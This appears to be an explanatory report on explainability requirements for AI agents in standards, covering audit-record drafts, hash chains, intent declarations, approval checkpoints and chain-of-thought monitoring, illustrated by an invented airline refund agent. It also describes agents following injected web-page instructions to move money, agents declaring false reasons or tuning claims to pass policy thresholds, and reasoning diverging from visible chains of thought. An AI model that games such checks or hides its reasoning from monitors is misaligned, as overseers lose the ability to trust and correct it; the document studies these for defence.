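# Explainability of AI agent decisions as a standards requirement, and its cost in performance and privacy

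## What it means to explain an agent's decision, and how a standard could require it

Explainability, in artificial intelligence, is the capacity of a system, or of the people who run it, to give reasons for what the system does. Research on it developed around models that make one prediction at a time, such as a credit score or a diagnosis from a scan. In the last few years companies have also built AI agents, in which a language model works toward a goal over several steps by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Agents now write code, manage email and shop for their users, and standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) have begun work on common rules for them.

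People disagree about what explanation those rules should require. Some want a verifiable record of every action, some want the agent to state its reasons, and some want an explanation for the person the decision affects. Others would keep explanation out of the technical protocols altogether. Explanation can slow agents down, add expense, and expose private information and trade secrets, and nobody has shown conclusively how much benefit it brings.

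### From outputs to trajectories

Any part of an AI agent can contribute to its decisions, including the software around its model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The definition also covers agents with several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

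Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference from ordinary prediction into symbols. A classifier computes y = f(x), and an explanation relates the one input x to the one output y. An agent's run is a trajectory:

(s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, ..., sT)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes (including tool calls), and o_t is the resulting observation. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory. A trace is the logged part of the trajectory: messages, tool calls, tool results and any reasoning the software recorded. The trace is nearly always smaller than the trajectory, because operators choose what to log and rarely store the model's internal numbers.

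An invented case shows what changes. A passenger asks an airline's agent for a refund, and the agent handles the request in six steps:

1. It reads the request.
2. It fetches the booking, which has the fare "flex" and a medical note attached.
3. It looks up the refund policy, under which flex fares are refundable and basic fares are not.
4. It writes "fare: basic" into its working notes, which is an error.
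5. It calls the tool that denies the refund.
6. It tells the passenger that the fare is not refundable.

The question "why this output?" is easy to answer for the refund agent's final message, but the answer is almost no help in finding the fault. The agent denied the refund because its notes listed a basic fare and the policy refuses refunds on basic fares. The fault is in the earlier note, and finding it requires asking why the agent took each action when it did, given what came before. Chaduvula and colleagues phrase this question as "why this action now", relative to the alternatives open to the agent in its current state, meaning its memory, the evidence it has retrieved, the tools it can call and its past observations. When the refund agent called the denial tool, it could presumably have approved the refund or read the booking again.

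### Five things that people call an explanation

Part of the difficulty is that people often confuse transparency, interpretability and explainability. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues distinguish them in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*. Transparency is whether an observer can access the relevant information. Interpretability is whether a particular observer can make sense of it. Explainability involves someone giving reasons to someone else. If the airline gave the passenger the whole trace, the run would become more transparent to her, but she might still not understand from a page of tool arguments why she lost her refund.

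The reasons can take several forms. The simplest is a record of events, which lists in order the request, the booking lookup and its result, the policy lookup, the note, the denial call with its arguments, and the final message. An investigator can quickly find the error by comparing the booking result with the note. The record shows where the error occurred but not why. It may also contain the passenger's medical note, which had no bearing on the fare.

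A stated reason is the agent's own account of its decision, for instance "I denied the refund because the fare is basic." Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the behaviour. This one may well be faithful, since the note probably did drive the denial, but it is still wrong about the ticket. An agent can also give a reason that is true but played no part in its choice. Chaduvula and colleagues consider written reasoning necessary but insufficient, because it is self-reported and can diverge from the real causes, especially when tool results or memory updates dominate later decisions. They would link each stated intention to the logged action and the tool's output to reveal any mismatch.

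Attribution scores how much each input or earlier step contributed to an output or action. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs with a formula from game theory. Either method would probably attribute the denial mostly to "fare: basic" and only slightly to the booking. False text can still score high, because the score measures only influence. Chaduvula and colleagues add that scores for a single step are informative only alongside the actions the agent considered, the state its choice depended on, and some way of combining the steps into one account.

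Woodgate and colleagues describe a counterfactual explanation as comparing the case in which an event happened with one in which it did not, and identifying the factor that differs. An engineer might learn that the agent would have approved the refund had the note read "fare: flex". She can check this by restoring the agent to that point, correcting the note and running it again, preferably many times, since language models do not always give the same output. The passenger would more likely read, "Had you bought a flex fare, you would have received a refund." The passenger did buy a flex fare, so this explanation, though based on the error in the note, shows the wrong fact to the one person sure to notice it.

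The remaining kind of explanation is an account of the model's internal computation. Mechanistic interpretability aims to provide this by reverse-engineering neural networks to find the circuits behind a behaviour. In principle, it could show why the model wrote "basic" after reading "flex", which the record does not show. But Chaduvula and colleagues observe that these methods remain focused on a single inference step. An airline that rents its model from a supplier also usually has no access to the model's internals.

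### How a standard makes a demand

A technical standard consists largely of numbered clauses, and the verb in each clause determines how binding it is. In International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's core protocols, uses MUST, SHOULD and MAY. A product conforms if it meets every mandatory clause that applies to it, so a vendor can skip a recommendation and still claim conformance. Much of the argument over explanation is therefore about whether a standard should require it or only recommend it.

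A mandatory clause also needs a conformance test, which decides whether a product meets it. For the airline, one candidate clause is "The agent shall log every tool call with its time, arguments and result." This is easy to test, because a tester can send the agent trial requests and compare the log with the calls that arrive at the booking and refund systems. Another candidate is "The agent shall give the true reason for every denial." Here the tester has no independent record to compare with the stated reason. The tester can check that a reason is present, has the required format and agrees with the trace, but determining whether it reports what drove the model is a research problem. A test laboratory cannot fairly fail a product on that point until there is a measurement on which two laboratories would agree.

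The type of document that contains the clause also matters. A wire protocol specifies the messages that pass between agents, tools and users. The usual examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. Only these messages are visible at the protocol level. The airline agent's lookups, its denial call and its conversation with the passenger all cross a boundary between programs. But if the agent keeps its notes in its own memory, the bad note never crosses that boundary, so a log of protocol messages could include everything except the mistake.

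A record format specifies what each log entry contains and how an outsider can detect changes to it. Its drafters can choose to include writes to the agent's memory. A management standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, applies to the organisation. Auditors check whether the airline assigns responsibility, assesses risks and follows up problems, so they could properly certify an airline whose agent misread this booking. A law binds companies whether or not they chose to adopt it, but legislators often leave the technical detail to standards, which can make a voluntary clause obligatory in practice.

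### Five questions for any requirement

Whatever the document, its drafters have to settle who produces the explanation, for whom, when, with what content, and how anyone tests compliance.

The explanation might come from the agent, the software around it, the system that a tool call reaches, or an employee who investigates later. The source matters because an agent that has misread a fare will tend to repeat the mistake in its reasons, while the booking system's log still records the fare as "flex".

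NIST's explainability work, which predates today's agents, sorted explanations by purpose. *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a note from the law firm Wiley, lists the purposes as benefit to the user, acceptance by society, regulatory compliance, system development, and benefit to the system's owner. People with different purposes can need different explanations of the same decision. The airline's engineer wants to find the bad note, so he or she needs an explanation that identifies the cause. The passenger wants grounds to accept or contest the denial, so she may find it more useful to have what Woodgate and colleagues call a normative explanation, which appeals to a rule such as the refund policy.

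What an explanation can change depends on when it is given. Before acting, an agent can pause at an authorization checkpoint, a protocol message that asks for approval, and an explanation given there can help a supervisor decide whether to allow the action. After the action, an explanation can support an appeal or a repair. An earlier explanation is not always more useful, since a supervisor who sees only "deny refund, fare basic" at the checkpoint will probably approve the denial.

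Drafters must choose which of the kinds of explanation above to require, and decide how minor a decision must be to need none. The Wiley note raised this second issue about NIST's earlier framework, which seemed to allow for an explanation of every AI decision, even a low-risk one, and that may be neither feasible nor optimal. How an explanation can be tested, if it can be tested at all, depends on the drafters' other choices. An airline can check a record of tool calls against the records on its own servers. A plain-language account of the agent's reasoning for a passenger is harder to test, because it requires finding out whether the account is true and whether the passenger understood it.

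### Where agent standards stand

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars: helping industry develop agent standards and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies; fostering community-maintained open-source protocols; and advancing research on agent security and identity. On the project's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards. The law firm Jones Walker infers that NIST intends to coordinate rather than mandate, which seems right.

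*NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a guide from CallSphere, a company that sells AI voice agents, describes four pillars, including one for transparency and explainability, and claims that NIST requires explanations in three tiers. Routine decisions would need a log of the action and its main input; consequential ones, the chain of reasoning, the alternatives and a confidence level; and high-impact ones, a full reasoning trace that a human can review. But NIST's two pages on the initiative contain three pillars, no tiers and no requirement to explain anything, and at the launch NIST said its guidelines would come in "the months ahead". The tiers are therefore best treated as CallSphere's own proposal. Scaling the content of explanations to the stakes is reasonable, but the scheme offers no test of whether the logged reasoning is true. CallSphere's example of a consequential decision is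 a $45 refund, and an agent could satisfy that tier with a fluent paragraph about a basic fare, whether or not the fare was the reason for its decision.

NIST's other output on agents deals mostly with identity and incidents. Shortly before the launch, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew around 650 responses during a comment period from 5 February to 2 April. Booth and three co-authors followed it on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets include a tamper-evident trail of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. This trail, a record of events, is the closest the tenets come to an explanation requirement. The tenets are a non-binding blueprint.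 NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet all of them, and it has yet to publish a planned practice guide with worked implementations. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, one of the co-authors, told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts this kind of work.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also includes collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, as the fifth of ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. (The guidance uses "super intelligence" for AI, as an executive order of September 2026 requires of federal agencies.) It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. The refund agent's error appears to fall outside this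 definition, because the agent used its ordinary tools for their ordinary purpose but relied on a wrong fact.

Other bodies are also working on protocols. Individuals have submitted drafts on agent records to the IETF, but individual drafts have no formal standing there. The W3C hosts the *AI Agent Protocol Community Group*, which is open to anyone, but community group specifications are not W3C standards. The scope listed on the group's page covers communication between agents, identity, descriptions of capabilities, security and privacy, and compatibility with existing web protocols, but not explanation. The closest provision is in the group's unfinished white paper, which proposes that agents authorise routine operations themselves and that protocols support human confirmation for sensitive ones, such as payments, signing agreements and access to private data. Going by those examples,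 the airline's agent might have had to ask a person before opening a booking that contained a medical note, but could have denied the refund without asking.

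## The view that standards should require a verifiable record of actions

Supporters of this view argue that a standard can enforce only what a tester can check, which includes a log of an agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasons. They would require the log now, in a form outsiders can verify, and leave reasons out until someone knows how to certify them.

The case is most persuasive when several companies' agents share a task. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong. The agents' requests can show this without anyone having to understand the models.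 If the user's agent asked for a cheap fare and the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the agency is probably at fault. But each company's log may cover only its own part of the exchange, and each company has a motive to blame the others.

### What the drafts would record

Four drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026 try to specify such a record. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define a file format for a whole session. Each file names the model and its provider, and contains an ordered list of entries. The entries come in five types, shown here with the airline's refund agent as the example:

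| Entry type | Required content | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Message | None beyond the sender's role | The passenger's request; the agent's final answer |
| Tool call | Tool name and input | The booking lookup; the denial |
| Tool result | Output | The booking, with the fare "flex" |
| Reasoning | Content, which may be empty | Any text in which the model worked out what to do |
| System event | Kind of event | The start of the session; a change of permissions |

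In the February version, timestamps on entries and labels linking tool calls to their results are both optional, and the format accepts an empty list of entries. A tester can therefore confirm that a file is well formed without learning whether it is complete. A standard that adopted the format would need a separate clause on what operators must record.

This draft goes beyond a pure record of actions because it includes reasoning entries. One of its seven goals is to help people detect inconsistencies between an agent's reasoning and its actions. If the refund agent had written "flex fare, so approve" and then called the denial tool, a simple program could probably catch the contradiction. In the actual run, the reasoning and the action would have agreed because both relied on "basic", and the contradiction was between the tool result and the note.

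Birkholz and colleagues also want operators to be able to notice when an agent's visible chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts, differs from the reasoning that produced its actions. This is much harder because the file contains at most the visible text. Some providers encrypt the chain of thought, so an auditor can read it only with the provider's cooperation.

Kühlewind and Birkholz are more concerned with linking records across companies. They propose four types of record. Interaction records cover prompts, approvals, refusals and dialogue between agents. Delegation records cover who gave authority to whom, with what scope and limits. Authorization transition records cover changes in permission, such as a user's approval that extends an agent's access from reading a calendar to writing in it. Action records cover what happened at the point where an action took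 effect. Every record carries an identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event before it, so an auditor can follow the flight booking from "cheap flight" to the business-class ticket. The services that agents call would also record each request they receive, which gives the auditor a second account to compare with the agent's.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies the individual record most tightly, with twelve mandatory fields:

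- identifiers for the record, the session and the agent, and the version of the agent's software
- the time of the event
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- the agent's trust level, from L0 for an agent with no cryptographic identity to L4 for full mutual authentication
- whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action
- the identifier of the previous record, and a hash of that record

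The action types are tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle event. None of them clearly covers an agent writing to its own memory, so the mistaken note "fare: basic" might not be recorded in the trail. To protect privacy, Sharif also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, which store hashes of them instead. The trail would show that the refund agent looked up a booking, but the word "flex" would appear only as a 64-character hash. The airline would have to keep the text in a separate system, where an auditor could check it against the hash. The text of the agent's reasoning is also kept out of the records, and including a hash of it is optional.

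For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires authorization to be recorded before the agent takes any action that changes something outside itself, such as making a payment or sending a message. A log written only afterwards cannot prove that permission was checked before the action. The record shows that the action was authorized, but not what the agent intended.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) points out that a log of actions misses whatever did not happen. If an agent has permission to pay a refund and never uses it, there is no action to log. The paper proposes instead that the component that grants or refuses permission sign a record of every decision, so that refusals, expired permissions and unused ones would all appear. At the airline, such records might show that the agent asked to open the medical note and the system refused,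 or that the agent could have approved the refund it denied. Because the records cover the access-control system's decisions, they show what options the agent had but not why it chose the one it did.

A recorded refusal also proves little unless the component that refused could block the action. B therefore proposes that each record state whether the component that produced it enforces its decisions or only advises.

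### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash under SHA-256, the function Sharif uses. Each record in the chain contains the hash of the one before it:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

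JCS puts the record into one fixed layout, so that every program hashes exactly the same bytes, and "hex" writes the result as 64 characters. Here is a simplified chain for three steps of the refund run, with contents in plain text and invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Content | prev_hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passenger requests a refund | none |
| 2 | Booking lookup returns "fare: flex" | 4c1e |
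| 3 | Agent notes "fare: basic" | 9a07 |

Suppose an airline employee later changes "flex" to "basic" in record 2 to make the denial look correct. The altered record has the hash e3b1, but record 3 still contains 9a07. Anyone who recomputes the hash will find the mismatch, and Sharif's rules require the verifier to flag the trail as tampered with.

The employee could try to repair the chain by writing e3b1 into record 3. In a longer chain, that would break the link from record 4, and fixing record 4 would break the link from record 5, but a computer can recompute every link in moments. A hash chain on its own can therefore be used to detect an edit only if the person who made it cannot rewrite all the later records.

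Signatures make tampering harder. Sharif allows each record to be signed with the agent's private key, so an employee without the key cannot sign an altered record. But the signatures are optional, and the airline, which runs the agent, will often control the key. An operator with the key can change record 2, re-sign it, put the new hash into record 3, re-sign that, and hand over a chain that passes every check.

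An outside receipt closes this gap. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), an architecture from an IETF working group. The airline would send a signed statement about each record to a transparency service, preferably one it doesn't run itself. The service adds the statement to a log that permits additions but no changes, and returns a receipt as proof of registration. The statement can contain just the record's hash, so the passenger's medical note doesn't have to leave the airline.

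If the airline later rewrites its chain, record 2 will have the hash e3b1, but the service registered 9a07 on the day of the refund request. The airline could register the new version too, but the log would show both versions in the order they were registered. To guard against a dishonest service, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering with several services and checking that their logs match.

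A receipt protects a record only once it is registered. If the airline's software had written "basic" into record 2 from the start, the chain, the signatures and the receipt would all be valid. According to the security section of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, a valid signature establishes who produced a record, not whether its contents are true, and an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Presenters at an IETF meeting in March 2026 made a much stronger claim, promoting the format as "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

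The usual remedy is to have something other than the agent write the record, such as a gateway that all its tool calls pass through. Sharif recommends this for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, and lets other agents write their own records. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat an independent auditing service as essential to accountability, although their September version also allows an agent's operator to store the records itself, which requires more trust in that operator.

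Independence is easier to arrange for the flight booking than for the refund, because three companies took part in the booking and each can contradict the others. For the refund, the airline may run the agent, the booking system and the audit store, and Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture does not solve the problem of one operator colluding across all roles. A receipt issued promptly would still help the passenger, because the airline would have had to falsify the lookup before she complained.

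Receipts also do not establish the order of events recorded by different systems. Suppose the airline requires a supervisor's approval before large refunds. The approval and payment records may match even if the approval came after the payment. A hash chain does not settle this, since it orders only the events it contains. One of B's solutions is for each approval to generate an unpredictable, single-use code that the payment system needs before it can pay. The payment then cannot have come before the approval, regardless of the recorded times. The code also needs an expiry rule, or an old approval could justify a payment months later. Where nothing establishes the order, B would require it to be recorded as unknown.

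### Status of the drafts

An Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. By their dates, all four drafts remain current in December 2026:

| Draft | First version | Latest version | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Early March 2027 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | May 2026 | 7 September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |
| Sharif | 29 March 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 19 February 2027 |
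| B | 13 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 14 February 2027 |

Birkholz and colleagues let their first version lapse on 29 August and posted the next one two days later. No working group appears to have adopted any of the drafts, so they have no formal standing at the IETF. Sharif and Birkholz and colleagues label their drafts "Standards Track" because that is the status they hope to reach.

A working group may yet take up the subject. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session toward forming one. The proposed work would mostly extend or adapt existing protocols, and the request lists only a data model for audit records as entirely new. In August B still described the group as proposed. Presenters at an IETF meeting in July suggested storing the records in vCon instead, an existing format for recorded conversations. Operators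 could then remove a reasoning entry that contains personal data and keep the rest of the trace.

### What law and current practice require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is the closest this view has to a legal basis. As quoted by Birkholz and colleagues, it requires that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". These include events relevant to identifying risks. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest. It probably would not cover the refund agent, because the Act does not list airline refunds as a high-risk use.

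Article 12 also requires less than the drafts offer, since an ordinary unsigned log could probably satisfy it. Birkholz and colleagues compare eleven legal and industry frameworks and state that all of them require some protection against altered logs, but their examples all come from frameworks other than the AI Act, including the rules for payment cards and for US government cloud services. The drafts' summaries of the law also need checking, because Sharif attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12, while Birkholz and colleagues correctly cite Article 19.

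Some industry guidance also covers reasoning. Birkholz and colleagues quote the payment card industry's non-binding advice that, where possible, "logging should be sufficient to audit the prompt inputs and reasoning process".

Many companies already trace their agents, mainly to find faults. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes conventions that give these traces a common vocabulary. Its conventions for generative AI, still classed as under development in 2025, define a timed entry called a span for each agent run and tool use. A span can include the model, the tool's name and the amount of text processed, but it omits prompts and tool arguments unless the operator opts in. A trace of the refund run might therefore show a lookup and a denial but omit "flex" and "basic". The conventions also do not require signatures or hash chains. That is reasonable for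 engineers debugging their own systems, but it leaves an outsider with little to verify.

Kühlewind and Birkholz hope to build on existing tracing, possibly the W3C's format for passing trace identifiers between systems, though it would need additions for identity, delegation and authorization. They have not yet worked out how their records would relate to OpenTelemetry's.

MCP leaves more to the developer. Under its November 2025 version, a client "should" log tool usage for audit purposes, but the specification does not prescribe a record format, retention period or signature. The protocol's own logging feature instead lets a server send the client diagnostic messages, whose content the server's developer chooses. A product can therefore conform to MCP whether it keeps a record of every tool call or of none. Requiring the log would take only a small change to the specification, but the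 log would not capture notes that an agent keeps in its own memory.

### Whether a record is enough

A complete record of the refund run would contain "flex" in step 2 and "basic" in step 4, but it would not show why the agent made the mistake. The model may have picked up the word from the refund policy it had just read, or it may have assumed that the booking was typical. The recorded actions would be the same in both cases.

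Supporters can reply that accountability does not depend on why the agent made the mistake. The passenger had a refundable fare, the airline's system showed that fare, and the airline's agent denied the refund. These facts are enough to order the refund and hold the airline responsible for the mistake, as it would be if a clerk had misread a screen. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly limit the auditor's task to determining whether the recorded behaviour matched the user's intent and the permissions in force at the time. They do not claim to align the model behind the agent.

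This reply is convincing for errors of fact and for actions that exceed an agent's permissions, because comparing the record with the rule is enough to show them. It is weaker when a decision is wrong because of the reason for it. Suppose the policy let the agent make exceptions for basic fares, and the agent refused one to a passenger because of her medical note. The record would show that the agent read the note and then refused, but it could look identical if the note had played no part. An investigator with thousands of records could compare refusal rates for passengers with and without medical notes, which is a good argument for keeping the records. The passenger has only her own record, which could not prove that the note counted against her. Similarly, the airline's engineer can see from the record that the agent miscopied the fare, but to prevent the same error again she would have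 to find out why the agent made it.

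## The view that agents should state their reasons before or as they act

A record of actions helps only after the event. The passenger might get her refund on appeal, but an airline whose agent has paid a fraudster may never recover the money. Some people therefore want agents to give their reasons before they act, so that a program or a person can check the reasons and stop a bad action.

Permission checks already stop some bad actions, but they are based only on what an agent is allowed to do. Suppose two agents ask to make the same payment, one because a manager told it to and the other because of text it found on a web page. An ordinary access-control system would treat the two requests alike. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that each agent declare why it is acting, so that the system could treat them differently. Other proposals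 would make the agent pause for approval, or would keep its chain of thought readable.

### Declaring intent before each action

Sato's draft, submitted to the IETF, relies on an enforcement component, which is software that sits between the agent and the systems it acts on. Each action goes through six stages:

1. The agent requests the action and submits a declaration in the same call.
2. The component checks that the declaration is complete and matches the agent's authorization.
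3. It signs the declaration and writes it to a log.
4. It applies the operator's policy, which permits or refuses the action.
5. It records the outcome.
6. If the action went ahead, it compares that action with the one declared.

In step 5 of the refund run, where the agent calls the tool that denies the refund, the declaration might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifiers and time | The declaration, session, booking and authorization; the time |
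| Step number | 3, after the two lookups (the agent's private note does not count) |
| Requested action | refund:deny |
| Goal | "Resolve the refund request under the refund policy" |
| Type of reason | Rule-based |
| Reason | "The policy refuses refunds on basic fares, and this fare is basic" |
| Confidence | 0.95 |
| Need for human judgment | None |

Because the log already contains this declaration when the refusal takes effect, the airline cannot invent a better reason after the passenger complains. Sato calls such fabrication "structurally impossible" in a conforming system. That claim covers only when the agent gave the reason. According to the draft's security section, a compromised agent may still declare something other than its actual reasoning.

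None of the six stages would necessarily stop the wrongful refusal. The final comparison checks only the action's name, so a declared "refund:deny" matches an actual "refund:deny". It would expose an agent that declared a refusal and then made a payment, but only after the payment. In Sato's May version, a mismatch also suspended the session until a person reviewed it, but the June version requires only a warning.

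The policy check comes early enough, but the draft does not require the component to give the policy engine the agent's one-sentence explanation. The engine receives the type of reason, the confidence score, whether the agent thinks it needs a human, and some other values. Sample policies in the May version permit a payment only if the agent is following an instruction, and let an agent close a booking only if its confidence is at least 0.8. The refund agent would pass a similar confidence test at 0.95, because it has no doubts about the fare.

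Sato has since added a safeguard against overconfidence. The component warns if, over ten or more declarations, more than 40% of an agent's high-confidence requests end in refusal or referral to a person. But this measures how often the policy stops the agent rather than how often the agent is wrong. The refund denial would count in the agent's favour because the policy permitted it.

The airline could catch the error without a declaration, using a policy that reads the fare from the booking system and blocks any denial on a flex fare. A declaration is more useful where nobody can write the rule in advance, such as when the agent may make exceptions, because it shows a reviewer which facts the agent says it relied on. For a program to check those facts against the booking, the agent would have to state them in a structured form, such as "fare: basic".

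Sato's worked example shows the process at its best. The policy blocks a payment, and the agent tries again, declaring that the amount exceeds what it may pay alone and that it needs a human decision. The component holds the payment until a person approves it. The policy blocked the payment, but the declaration gives the approver an explanation of the request.

Some details of the draft weaken the declarations:

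- After a refusal, the component must tell the agent which declared values would have led to permission. This is meant to prevent pointless retries, but it also shows an agent what to claim. One example in the draft tells the agent that it needs a confidence of 0.75 or above, even though the security section forbids guidance that reveals exploitable thresholds.
- Agents with limited reasoning ability may submit a thin version with no reason at all. The draft only recommends requiring the full version for high-risk actions.
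- Declarations must not contain personally identifiable information. This protects the passenger, but if the agent had refused her an exception because of her medical note, an honest declaration might break the rule.

Sato also claims that the declarations satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but that article asks only for a record of events.

The June version is an individual draft that expires on 30 December 2026. *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026), also an individual draft, combines stated intent with human approval gates and expires on 20 January 2027.

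### Pausing for approval

The draft *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) would have agents pause at authorization checkpoints and request approval for specific actions. The request goes to an orchestrator, an agent that delegates a long task to other agents. The orchestrator can decide by policy or pass the request to a user.

Under requirement B2-2 in Reddy and colleagues' May version, the request must give "sufficient context" for an informed decision, including the action and its potential consequences. In the August version, it must state the action and "the effect it would have", so that the orchestrator has enough information to decide. Neither version requires the agent's reasons, and the August version also places an agent's internal planning out of scope.

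The draft sets requirements for a message but does not define its format. If the airline's customer-service system had delegated the refund request, the checkpoint message for step 5 might contain:

- **Action:** deny the refund on this booking
- **Effect:** the airline keeps the fare and the passenger receives no money
- **Possible responses:** approve, deny, or approve with changes (B2-3)
- **Time limit:** ten minutes, after which the agent halts this part of the task (B2-4)

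Everything in this message is true. It omits the fare class because the fare class is a reason for the denial, not an effect of it. A supervisor would have to open the booking to find the mistake, and nothing in the message suggests checking the fare. Sato's declaration contains a false statement, "this fare is basic", but the supervisor can check that statement against the booking. A checkpoint request should therefore include the facts behind the action, preferably each with a link to the tool result it came from.

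Checkpoints work better for payments, where the effect alone often reveals the problem. A supervisor who reads "transfer $40,000 to an account added today" has grounds to refuse without knowing the agent's reason. Two requirements added since May also limit what an approval covers. B2-5 restricts it to the action in the request, and B2-6 provides for approving sensitive operations one at a time instead of under a broad permission granted earlier.

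The draft does not list the actions that need a checkpoint. Operators will probably think first of payments and deletions, and could easily leave out a refusal that moves no money. Even with a checkpoint, protection depends on whether approvers read what they are shown.

The August version, which runs until 27 February 2027, replaced the May version before its expiry date of 23 November 2026. The IETF's status page for the May version listed it as an individual draft with no assigned publication stream. The draft is labelled "Informational", so even if the IETF published it, it would guide later protocols but would not be a standard.

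### Keeping the chain of thought readable

Agents write declarations and checkpoint messages for an overseer, whereas a model writes a chain of thought as part of working out what to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes using automated monitors to read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Its roughly forty authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

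They give two reasons to expect the text to be informative. The first is that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through the layers in only one direction as the model generates each piece of text. The results of later layers can reach earlier ones only through text the model has already written, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. The second is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

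Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final answers, without directly rewarding or penalising the chain of thought. That reasoning may therefore show things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues cite agents that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of tool calls would show the transfer but not that a web page had prompted it.

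A readable chain of thought might also explain the refund agent's mistake, which the record of actions cannot. If the model had written "the policy discusses basic fares, so this is probably one" before making its note, the airline's engineer would know where "basic" came from. By step 5, though, the text would probably just repeat that the fare is basic. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would see the policy applied correctly, so it would also need the booking to catch the error. The model may also have written nothing about the fare, because copying one word doesn't require extended reasoning. The argument from the transformer's design applies only to hard tasks, and many of the tasks agents do for customers are easy.

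Korbak and colleagues warn that several developments could make chains of thought less informative:

- Much heavier training on final answers could let the text drift away from ordinary language.
- If developers reward the text itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, it may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.
- Training on the final answers can affect the chain of thought indirectly, because the same parts of the model produce both.
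- New designs may let models reason at length without writing anything.

They recommend that developers measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought or actions. Developers would publish the results in their system cards, which describe a model's testing, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

A standard could adopt these recommendations, but it would need a way to test whether agents meet them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that a general-purpose language model can score from a prompt. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The explanation "The fare is basic and the policy refuses basic fares, so deny" would score well on both, even though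 it is wrong about the ticket. There is also no agreed pass mark, and Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much monitorability is enough.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets a higher bar for developers who base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) on monitoring. They would also have to show that the model could not cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning.

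A mandatory clause could also do harm. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing chains of thought to users, because developers might then train models to write ones that look safe. A standard that required the airline to send chains of thought to passengers could therefore make them less informative. Showing them only to auditors would probably put less pressure on developers to do this. Korbak and colleagues also caution against firm commitments to keep chains of thought in their current form, since some training that slightly reduces monitorability might make models much safer.

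### What developers have promised

OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but it has accidentally graded some. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the language models that scored some training runs for recent OpenAI models could see the chains of thought. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

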